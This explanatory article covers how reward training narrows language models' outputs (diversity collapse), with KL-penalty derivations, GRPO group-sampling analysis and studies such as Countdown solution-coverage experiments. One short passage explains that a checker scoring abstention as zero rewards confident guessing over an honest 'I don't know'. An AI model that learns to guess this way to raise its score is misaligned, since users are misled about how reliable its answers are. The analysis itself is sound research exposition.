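# Capacities that language models lose when reinforcement learning narrows their outputs

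## How reward training narrows a model's outputs

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a person or a program grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Because the model's probabilities add up to one, the other answers become less likely. These can include answers a user would have wanted, such as a second way to do a calculation or an honest "I'm not sure". Researchers call this effect narrowing, or diversity collapse. They disagree about how much of it is damage, because many of the lost answers are wrong.

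### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer gives the probability of that answer. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could produce. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy, written π. Running the model means sampling from the policy, so the same question asked twice can get different replies.

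In an invented example, a model given the prompt "Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0" factorises correctly in 50% of its answers, applies the quadratic formula correctly in 20%, and gets the problem wrong in the other 30%.

Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, produces the base model. It adjusts the model to predict the next token over a huge and varied collection of text, which comes to minimising

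$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}\,[\log \pi(x)].$$

The logarithm heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that occurs. If textbooks factorise in 70% of worked solutions and use the formula in 30%, the best-scoring model predicts exactly that split. A model that gave the formula zero probability would take an infinite penalty the first time the formula appeared. Pretraining therefore rewards matching the whole distribution, including its rare parts.

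Reward training has a different objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\,[r(x)],$$

the average score r of the model's own outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe the change as one from a generative model, which should capture a diverse range of samples, to a policy in the strict sense, which should pick the best action. Let a correct solution to the quadratic earn 1 and a wrong one 0. The model above averages 0.7. A model that always factorises averages 1, and so does one that always uses the formula, and so does any mixture of the two. The objective has no term that holds the less common method in place. If the score favours factorising even slightly (say a human rater finds it tidier), the best policy never uses the formula at all. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a reward that captured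 human preferences perfectly, since the trouble lies in maximising an average and not in a faulty score.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's training score as it moves away from its starting distribution. The larger the penalty's coefficient β, the more a given departure must increase the reward to be worthwhile. The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, and how much variety it keeps depends on β and the rewards.

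### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a self-published book, gives the example of asking for the capital of France and getting back more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers deal with this in post-training, which usually has three stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) sets them out for an open model family in what has become a common order:

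- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses.
- Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements and then supplies the score. DPO, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and fits the preferences directly.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its score from a program, which checks whether the final answer matches or the code passes its tests.

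The stages of training use very different amounts of data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI that is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) count about 2.3 million example responses for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts in the post-training of the family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

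The order of these stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. Ettinger and colleagues also trained "RL-Zero" models by applying RLVR directly to the base model. Base training can itself include instructions and worked reasoning, as the late phase of Olmo 3's does deliberately, to prepare the model for later stages.

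Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can narrow a model without any reward, because the model learns to match the distribution of its training examples, which may itself be narrow. Two other models wrote all the reasoning traces for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, and Karouzos and colleagues point out that a faithful copy of such a restricted source will also be restricted. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all the training in between, including reinforcement learning.

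### One GRPO update

GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, is the algorithm behind many of the RLVR experiments. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One update goes roughly like this:

1. Take a prompt and draw a group of answers from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Score each answer. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model; in RLVR a program does it.
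3. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is that answer's advantage.
4. Raise the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lower it in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single update.
5. Charge for distance from a reference model, with coefficient β (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). Some recipes leave this out, the Olmo 3 one among them.

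Verma works through a group of four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the update reinforces the two correct answers and suppresses the two wrong ones. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the scores. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) treats this as a practical problem because learning stalls once the sampled answers are too alike. Reward training that narrows a model's outputs can therefore make further training less effective.

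The division in step 3 gives rare successes a large advantage. A lone correct answer in a group of eight gets about +2.6, while each of seven correct answers gets only about +0.4. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes and builds on, drops this division and a correction for answer length. But an answer gets an advantage only if the model samples it. A method that the model uses in 0.5% of its answers will appear in a group of 64 about 27% of the time, and in a group of eight about 4% of the time. When it doesn't appear, the update makes other correct answers more likely and the absent method tends to lose share, though it may gain if it has a lot in common with the answers that did well.

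### Entropy, sharpening and what the score leaves out

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is zero when one outcome has probability 1 and higher when the probability is spread over many outcomes. The hypothetical quadratic solver, with its 50/20/30 split, has an entropy of 1.49 bits if all wrong answers count as a single outcome.

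Sharpening means moving probability toward outputs that the model already favoured or that earn reward. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as tilting a model toward the responses it is most certain of, without any outside score. The paper starts from the premise that models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one, so the distribution can contain good answers as "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract. Sharpening is a benefit in this account, but the term is used more sceptically in the debate over RLVR. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) frames the central question as whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning ability or mainly improves its selection among things the base model could already do.

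An unrewarded capacity is an ability the model had before training and can keep or lose without changing its reward. Four such capacities appear repeatedly in the research.

If a pupil doesn't follow how a quadratic equation was solved by factorisation and asks for another method, the model should be able to give the quadratic formula.

Creative variety matters to a parent who asks for a new bedtime story every night and doesn't want the same hero each time.

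For questions such as what year a local bridge opened, about 70% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. The model abstains when it has no basis for an answer.

Some useful answers are rarely needed. A headache usually calls for rest and water, but for the rare person whose headache lifts whenever they leave the house, the useful answer is to suspect a carbon monoxide leak.

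Confidence differs slightly from the other cases because the reward can encourage the loss rather than merely fail to prevent it. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than an honest abstention. But this depends on the reward's design, and Tu and colleagues note that some RLVR rewards include a component for well-judged refusals.

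### Counting what a model can reach

The usual tool for finding lost abilities is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute

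$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible k-sized selections from those samples that contain at least one success. Putting the measured success rate straight into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 2% of the time and B 40% of the time. The trained model never solves A but solves B 90% of the time.

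| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, success per try | 2% | 0% |
| Problem B, success per try | 40% | 90% |
| pass@1 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| pass@5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| pass@100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

With one try each, the trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model. With a hundred tries, the base model almost always solves B and solves A with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87, for an average of 0.93. The trained model stays at 0.50 however many tries it gets. The two curves cross at around five tries.

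Neither column alone measures a model's true ability. Pass@k assumes that the correct answer can be identified among the k samples, as it can with unit tests for code. For a user who reads a single reply, the relevant figure is the top-line 0.45. Pass@k also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. In one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred, so a comparison at a single setting can favour one side. A model can also get a perfect pass@k score while solving every problem the same way, so some studies measure coverage, the share of a problem's distinct correct solutions that a model reaches within a fixed number of samples.

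### Fewer errors, suppressed capacities, erased capacities

In the quadratic example, suppose training removes the wrong 30% of answers and leaves the two correct methods in their old proportions, at about 71% and 29%. Entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.86, but nothing useful is lost. If instead factorising climbs to 99% and the formula drops to 1%, entropy falls to 0.08 bits. Both models are always right and earn full reward, but a pupil might notice that the second almost never uses the formula.

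Karouzos and colleagues separate these cases by measuring how much a model's answers differ from one another twice, first over all 16 samples for a prompt and then over the correct ones alone. Whatever narrowing survives in the second measurement is not error removal. (How much survives varies a lot with the task.)

The formula in the 99/1 model is suppressed. It rarely appears unprompted, but 300 samples would very probably contain it, and a direct request might elicit it at once. A capacity is erased if the methods tried cannot elicit it, though an eleventh prompt may succeed where ten have failed. Zero successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with a true success rate of 1% will fail 200 times in a row about 13% of the time. An experimenter therefore couldn't observe the "never" of problem A, which the example assumes.

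### What different studies can establish

Derivations from the training objective show which policy it favours. They explain why a policy trained all the way to its optimum would narrow, but real runs stop well short of that point. Controlled training runs, which change one ingredient such as β or the reward and keep the rest fixed, give the best evidence about causes, though usually at a scale far below the largest commercial models.

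Comparing released models with their starting models covers systems that people use, but it combines the effects of every difference between the two checkpoints. Model families like Olmo 3, which have a public checkpoint for each training stage, only reduce this problem, because each stage introduces new data as well as a new method. Some audits give the same prompts to many deployed models, which can show what users get. Others repeat published measurements under matched conditions, which can show that a reported gain shrinks when both models have the same number of tries. Audits of either kind seldom show why these results occur.

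Recovery experiments try to bring back lost behaviour by prompting, heavier sampling or further training. They are the main way to tell whether reinforcement learning suppressed a capacity or erased it. A successful prompt shows that the capacity was still there, but a failed prompt doesn't show that it is gone, since a different prompt might work. If further training restores the behaviour, the model may have either recovered the skill or learned it again. Transfer tests train a model on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Researchers use them to find out whether a model that reinforcement learning has narrowed on mathematics also writes narrower stories.

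## What the mathematics of reward maximisation predicts

### Starting probability times exp(reward/β)

For any single prompt, the best policy under a KL penalty takes only a few lines to derive. Write π₀ for the starting model and r(y) for the reward of an output y. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

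Now define a second distribution. Multiply each output's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divide by a constant Z that makes the results add up to one:

$$p_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p_β is the only optimal policy. Dymetman (2026) uses this result in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* to describe KL-penalised training as distribution matching. The reward, β and the starting model determine a target distribution, and training moves the policy toward it.

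When two outputs are compared, Z cancels:

$$\frac{p_\beta(y_1)}{p_\beta(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\times e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

One output can end up more likely than another only if it started out more likely or receives a higher reward. An output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

### Four methods with equal rewards

Suppose a model solves a problem by one of four correct methods, A to D, with probabilities of 30%, 10%, 5% and 5%, and gets it wrong the other 50% of the time. A checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

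| | A | B | C | D | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 43.9% | 14.6% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 26.9% |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 59.6% | 19.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.7% |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | about 0 |

A weaker penalty removes more errors, but A remains three times as likely as B in every row. At small β, each correct method's share has doubled. Entropy has fallen, but the only outputs lost are errors and any honest "I don't know" answers, which this checker also scores 0. Dymetman calls the limiting distribution the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the starting model of all policies that are always correct.

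The same β can have quite different effects on different models. By Dymetman's formulas, a target of 90% correct answers requires a β of about 0.45 for a model that starts at 50%, and about 0.23 for one that starts at 10%.

### A reward gap of 0.1

If one method earns 1.1 instead of 1, perhaps because the score includes a small bonus for tidy layout, the extra factor at β = 0.02 is exp(0.1/0.02) = e⁵, or about 148. If A gets the bonus, the optimum uses A 99.6% of the time, B about 0.2%, and C and D about 0.1% each. If D gets the bonus instead, D climbs from 5% to 94% and A drops to 4%. A bonus of 0.036 would be enough to bring D level with A.

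The small bonus has a large effect because the KL penalty only slightly favours keeping all four methods. Removing the errors and keeping the methods in proportion gives a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. Keeping only A gives ln(1/0.3), about 1.20. Multiplied by β, the difference of 0.51 becomes an extra penalty of about 0.01 of reward for dropping B, C and D, which is a tenth of the 0.1 bonus.

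In theory, a strict right-or-wrong checker reduces variety less than a learned reward model, which rarely gives two good answers exactly the same score. This advantage disappears once a developer adds format or length bonuses to the checker.

### Is the objective itself to blame?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective causes mode collapse "by construction", whichever algorithm optimises it. In mode collapse, one cluster of similar outputs, called a mode, takes nearly all the probability. If the optimum is concentrated on one mode, more computing power and better optimisation only make the model collapse sooner.

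The argument rests on two consequences of the ratio formula. First, differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. An earlier version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), gives the example of a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a setting it describes as common. If two outputs start out equally likely, the one with the higher reward becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Second, outputs with equal rewards keep their starting ratio, so no choice of β makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

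The reward-gap half is hard to dispute. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that grade individual reasoning steps, proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives every output a nonzero probability and concludes that the optimum cannot collapse. The proof is sound, but a probability of one in 10⁴³ is also nonzero, and an output that unlikely will never be sampled in practice.

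Whether equal rewards cause collapse depends on how collapse is defined. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. A policy fails that test if a correct method rises from 0.01% to only 0.02%, even though training has doubled the method's share. Dymetman calls the same limit the ideal resolution. His reading seems better for judging what a model loses, because equal rewards preserve an imbalance that the starting model already had, whereas a reward gap removes methods that the model used to use.

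The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), deals with both. In each batch it picks an anchor z, the good answer with the highest starting probability, and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second term exactly cancels the anchor's initial advantage. In the four-method case at β = 0.02, with A as the anchor, B gets an extra 0.022 and C and D get 0.036 each, and the optimum becomes 25% for each method. MARA overwrites all rewards above the threshold, so it removes the 0.1 bonus along with any reward differences that reflect real quality. The developer's choice of threshold therefore matters a lot. MARA equalises individual texts, so a method that can be worded in many ways would still get more than an equal share.

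In the simplest of the preprint's three tests, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for either. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective collapsed onto a single number, while many runs with MARA ended near an even split and still earned full reward.

The second test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on chat prompts with a learned reward model, and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to creative questions. The starting model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96, a related algorithm called RLOO 3.88, and two versions of MARA 4.14 and 4.62. The standard errors are about 0.25, so GRPO and RLOO lost almost nothing and only the better MARA version stands out. On a measure based on meaning, every trained model, including those trained with MARA, gave less varied answers than the starting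 model.

In the third test, on drug-like molecules, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules on average at both thresholds of two tasks. In one case it found 6,834 against 6,569, but the number of structurally distinct groups among them fell from 67 to 59. The rescaling clearly works where the right answers are two digits, but its benefits for open-ended writing and chemistry are smaller and depend on the measure.

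The two-digit test also produced a result that the formula doesn't explain. Both digits earned the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the starting model's ratio between them. Instead, nearly every run settled on one digit. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured, and any run that settled on 2 reversed a preference that the optimum would have kept.

### When the policy cannot or does not reach the optimum

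Some training recipes leave out the KL penalty. Reward maximisation then has no unique optimum, because every mixture of correct methods earns full reward. Which mixture the model ends up with depends on the path that training takes.

That path favours common methods even when the gradient is computed exactly, without random sampling. A model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. In a simple policy with one logit per method, an exact gradient step raises a correct method's logit in proportion to the method's current probability. The first step therefore raises A's logit six times as much as C's, though both methods are always right. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to this maximisation of average reward and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. The paper instead proposes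 dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, which removes the advantage of common outcomes.

Researchers also disagree about how the kind of penalty affects collapse. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own outputs. The forward KL divergence averages over the other distribution's outputs and is large when the policy leaves any of them out. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the "mode-seeking" behaviour of reverse KL, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) makes a similar case for alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this behaviour occurs only when a model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A flexible enough model reaches the target under either divergence. They add that putting a forward KL penalty on top of a reward doesn't make training equivalent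 to minimising forward KL to a target.

Dymetman doubts that language models are flexible enough to reproduce the filtered model. Doing so requires the right probabilities at every branching point of every answer, while always giving one memorised correct answer is easy. In the four-method case at β = 0.02, a policy that keeps all four methods in proportion and never errs scores 0.986. If the model can do no better than keep the proportions and err 2% of the time, it scores 0.968, which is lower than the 0.976 scored by a policy that uses only A and never errs.

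Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first digit equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained policy chose each digit based only on the one before it, so it could not use the first digit when choosing the last. At β = 0.2 the best policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model would have put about 49% on the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, to which the policy gave very little probability.

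Some policies under the same restriction were much closer to the filtered model, but the closest by forward KL was correct only about 39% of the time. The restriction therefore forced a trade-off between variety and accuracy. A large language model conditions each token on its whole answer so far, and nobody has shown how often it is subject to such a sharp trade-off. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. He also reports that a policy without the restriction still collapsed at small β under exact gradient steps, so limited flexibility cannot be the only cause.

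### Rare methods in small groups

Real training also depends on chance, because a GRPO update can reinforce only the answers it samples. If a correct method has a 2% probability of appearing in each answer, its probability of appearing at least once in a group of eight, a common size, is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%.

Some of the groups that miss it are harmless, because their answers are all right or all wrong and produce no update. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the probability that an update does change the model and yet misses the rare method. If the model is right with probability μ, the rare correct method has probability τ, and the group has N answers, it is

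$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that no answer in the group uses the rare method. The other two subtract the chance that every answer is right without it and the chance that every answer is wrong. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare method, so the risk of losing that method is greatest at intermediate group sizes.

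Plyusov and colleagues looked for this pattern by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with five group sizes. The second column of the table gives the result of their formula for a method with τ = 2% in a model with μ = 50%. The other columns are their measurements, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for a fixed set of correct answers that were already rare in the starting model, and a higher number means training has made them less likely.

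| Group size | Update misses a 2% method (calculated) | pass@1 | pass@256 | Loss of likelihood on rare correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 36.2 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 81% | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 84% | 37.3 | 64.1 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 72% | 38.4 | 67.5 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 52% | 39.2 | 70.1 | 0.52 |

The starting model scored 10.9 on pass@1 (single-try accuracy) and 70.5 on pass@256. Training more than tripled pass@1 at every group size. Pass@256 fell by about six points with groups of eight but rose with groups of two.

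The columns match more closely than they should, given that a model's success rate varies from prompt to prompt and changes during training. At μ = 90%, the calculated peak would move to a group size of about 17. Plyusov and colleagues claim only that the overall shape agrees. They also ran a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of them. At a group size of 131,072, almost no correct action lost probability, but groups that large are impractical for a language model.

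F-GRPO, a proposed remedy, multiplies all the advantages in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight therefore keeps 35% of its usual influence, while a group with one keeps 94%. With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3, about what ordinary GRPO achieved with groups of 32, and raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. Across three models and three algorithms, pass@256 rose by an average of 3.9 points, with gains ranging from 0.3 to 8.1.

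The comparison runs in the same paper suggest that the sampling explanation is incomplete. Lowering the learning rate without any reweighting raised pass@256 to 69.2, most of the gain. A KL penalty raised it to 72.0, more than F-GRPO did, and left pass@1 almost unchanged at 37.2. That fits the derivation, in which the penalty breaks the tie between correct policies. The results also suggest that part of the loss that seems inherent to reinforcement learning comes from large steps and a missing penalty.

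A fall in pass@256 can have causes other than the loss of alternative methods. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes and accepted only one path per maze as correct. Pass@k still dropped early in training because the models stopped finding the correct path in some mazes altogether.

Wrong answers cause a different kind of damage, because their negative advantage also applies to tokens that did not contribute to the error. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO with groups of eight steadily suppressed rare uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning. A general entropy bonus made things worse, because it also encouraged irrelevant words. A penalty that protected only the plausible rare tokens raised average accuracy on five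 mathematics benchmarks to 60.17%, 2.66 points above the best earlier method.

### How one update affects the answers it missed

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, work out what happens to a correct method when the group doesn't contain it. They first confirm that the ideal optimum is benign, in that every correct method gains probability or at least keeps it. They then replace the true average with a batch of G answers. If output i appears N_i times with advantage A_i, the policy that is best for that batch is

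$$\hat\pi(i)=\frac{1}{Z'}\,\pi_0(i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{N_i A_i}{\beta G}\right).$$

If an output is not in the batch, N_i is zero and the exponential is 1, so the output's probability is divided by Z′. When Z′ is greater than 1, the probability of every output outside the batch falls, whether or not the output is correct. Fan and colleagues show that this must happen when the sampled correct answers were all more likely than the sampled wrong ones, which tends to be true once the model is doing well.

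Partway through training, the four-method model uses A 54% of the time, B 18%, and C and D 9% each, and makes errors the other 10%. Suppose a group of eight contains A five times, B twice and one error. About one group in five would miss both C and D. With β = 0.5, Z′ is 1.32. The best policy for this batch is right 96% of the time instead of 90%, but C and D each fall from 9% to 6.8%. B also falls, from 18% to 16.5%, despite being sampled and correct, because A gained so much more. A single gradient step moves the policy only part of the way, and a later group may contain C and raise its probability again, though C is now less likely to appear in that group.

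The update also affects other prompts, because all prompts share the network's parameters. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny classifier that has four labels: cat, dog, Persian and Siamese. They trained it only on Persian cats and rewarded both "cat" and "Persian". It always ended up using only one of the two labels, and chance in early sampling determined which. It also got worse at labelling Siamese cats, which were not in its training data, and it got worse faster when the two breeds had more similar features. Larger groups delayed the collapse without preventing it, and they made the side effect on Siamese cats stronger.

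Fan and colleagues tested a remedy that, like F-GRPO, gives more weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with groups of eight answers. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, average pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks was 76.4 with GRPO, 77.0 with the best competing method and 78.8 with theirs. Average accuracy per answer rose from 69.7 to 71.2. Fan and colleagues report each training method's best checkpoint and give no figures for the models before training. The results therefore support the reweighting but don't show how many correct solution methods GRPO removed or how many the remedy saved.

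### From ideal policies to real networks

Most of these derivations treat each prompt as a separate distribution that training can adjust freely. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can affect others, and theorists usually have to assume this interference away or simplify it. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) models reasoning as a series of choices between fixed skills, leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that learning at one step never interferes with another. It calls this model a "behavioral abstraction". Fan and colleagues include interference between prompts, but assume that the network responds linearly to small updates and that the effect on a related prompt is weakened by a single factor.

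Such assumptions are reasonable for showing that a mechanism can exist, but they don't show how large its effect is. Predicting how much probability a rare method will lose would require measuring that probability on every prompt throughout training, which nobody does. The outcome can vary widely with group size. In the F-GRPO experiments, the same model, trained on the same problems, ended six points below its starting pass@256 with groups of eight and more than four points above it with groups of two.

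It can even be uncertain whether training will make a given method more or less likely. A model trained on a hundred quadratics that factorise neatly will learn to factorise, and because its parameters are shared across problems, it may become less likely to use the quadratic formula on any of them. Adding a few quadratics that don't factorise would reward the formula and make it more likely again, including on the neat ones. The net effect depends on the mix of problems and on how much training on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others, and neither appears in the equation for the optimum.

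## Training runs that count how many correct methods survive

The derivations don't show how many correct methods a real training run removes. These are hard to count for ordinary mathematics problems because nobody has a complete list of the ways to solve one. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) therefore uses Countdown, a number puzzle small enough for a program to list every solution.

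### Every solution to a number puzzle

A Countdown puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target to reach by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the solutions include 4 × 7 + 5 − 9, 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 and (9 − 5) × 7 − 4. Zhou and Li count reorderings such as 4 × 7 and 7 × 4 as the same solution. They checked their solver against a second program that shared no code with it, and the two produced identical lists for 500 puzzles.

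Solution coverage is then the share of a puzzle's listed solutions that appear at least once in 320 answers, averaged over all the test puzzles. Zhou and Li also sort the solutions into "entrance families" by their first number and first operation. The first two solutions above belong to one family because they begin with "4 ×", while the third begins with "9 −" and belongs to another. The 150 test puzzles average about 2.5 families each.

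The families make it possible to separate two ways of losing a method. For a family b,

$$\pi(\text{solve via } b)=\pi(\text{start with } b)\times\pi(\text{finish correctly}\mid\text{started with } b).$$

A model may stop beginning its solutions with "9 −", or it may still begin that way but then get the arithmetic wrong. Coverage falls in both cases, but giving the model the first step would help only in the first case.

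### More correct answers, fewer different ones

Zhou and Li study two training runs. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B without a KL penalty, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO that compares each answer's score with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. For the second, they used public checkpoints from a GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They dropped 15 of the 150 test puzzles because those might have been in that run's training data.

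| Run and checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, untrained model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose 5.6-fold and coverage fell by two thirds. (The paper's text gives the rise in pass@1 as more than fiftyfold, but its table supports that figure only when the rise is measured from step 25, when pass@1 was 0.005.) In the GRPO series, pass@1 rose 3.5-fold and coverage fell by 43%.

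The untrained model had even lower coverage than the model at step 275. Fewer than 3% of its outputs followed the required format, so the checker rejected nearly all of them, regardless of the solutions they contained. Coverage rose as early training taught the format, then fell. Zhou and Li therefore measure the loss from step 50, the first checkpoint with a reliable format. Their figures show that later training removed solutions the model was giving at step 50, but they can't show how many solutions the untrained model would have found if it had used the required format.

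Average coverage could also fall because the model stops solving some puzzles. Zhou and Li check this with the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275. On these, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737 and coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. So the later model gave about 236 correct answers per puzzle instead of 37, but about half as many different solutions. Removing errors can't explain the drop in coverage, because coverage counts only correct solutions.

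Another 33 puzzles had solutions at step 50 and none at step 275, while no puzzle showed the reverse. Drawing 2,048 answers per puzzle still produced no solutions to any of the 33. These puzzles are weaker evidence of lost methods than the 58. In 320 tries at each, the later model never produced an answer that the checker could parse. The test's limit of 256 tokens per answer, compared with 1,024 in training, may partly explain this. Also, when Zhou and Li had the model continue from its own failed attempts without any hint, 11.7% of the continuations reached a valid solution.

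### Starting a method and finishing it

To find which tokens had become less likely, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions written by their solver and measured the probability the model gave each token at steps 25 and 275. The tokens up to the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average (a loss of 4.50 nats, or natural-log units, per token), while the tokens after it became only about 1.3 times less likely (0.28 nats). In the GRPO series, the losses were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token. The contrast is smaller over a whole solution because the opening is short. In the PPO run, the opening lost 8.5 nats in total and the rest lost 3.1, so the opening accounts for roughly three quarters of the loss.

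As a more direct test, Zhou and Li gave the model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and left it to finish the arithmetic. At step 275, it reached a valid solution from the chosen family 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening. Completing the same opening with random arithmetic would succeed about 7% of the time. At step 50, the model succeeded 11.3% of the time with the same opening, so by step 275 it had become better at finishing these methods while starting fewer of them.

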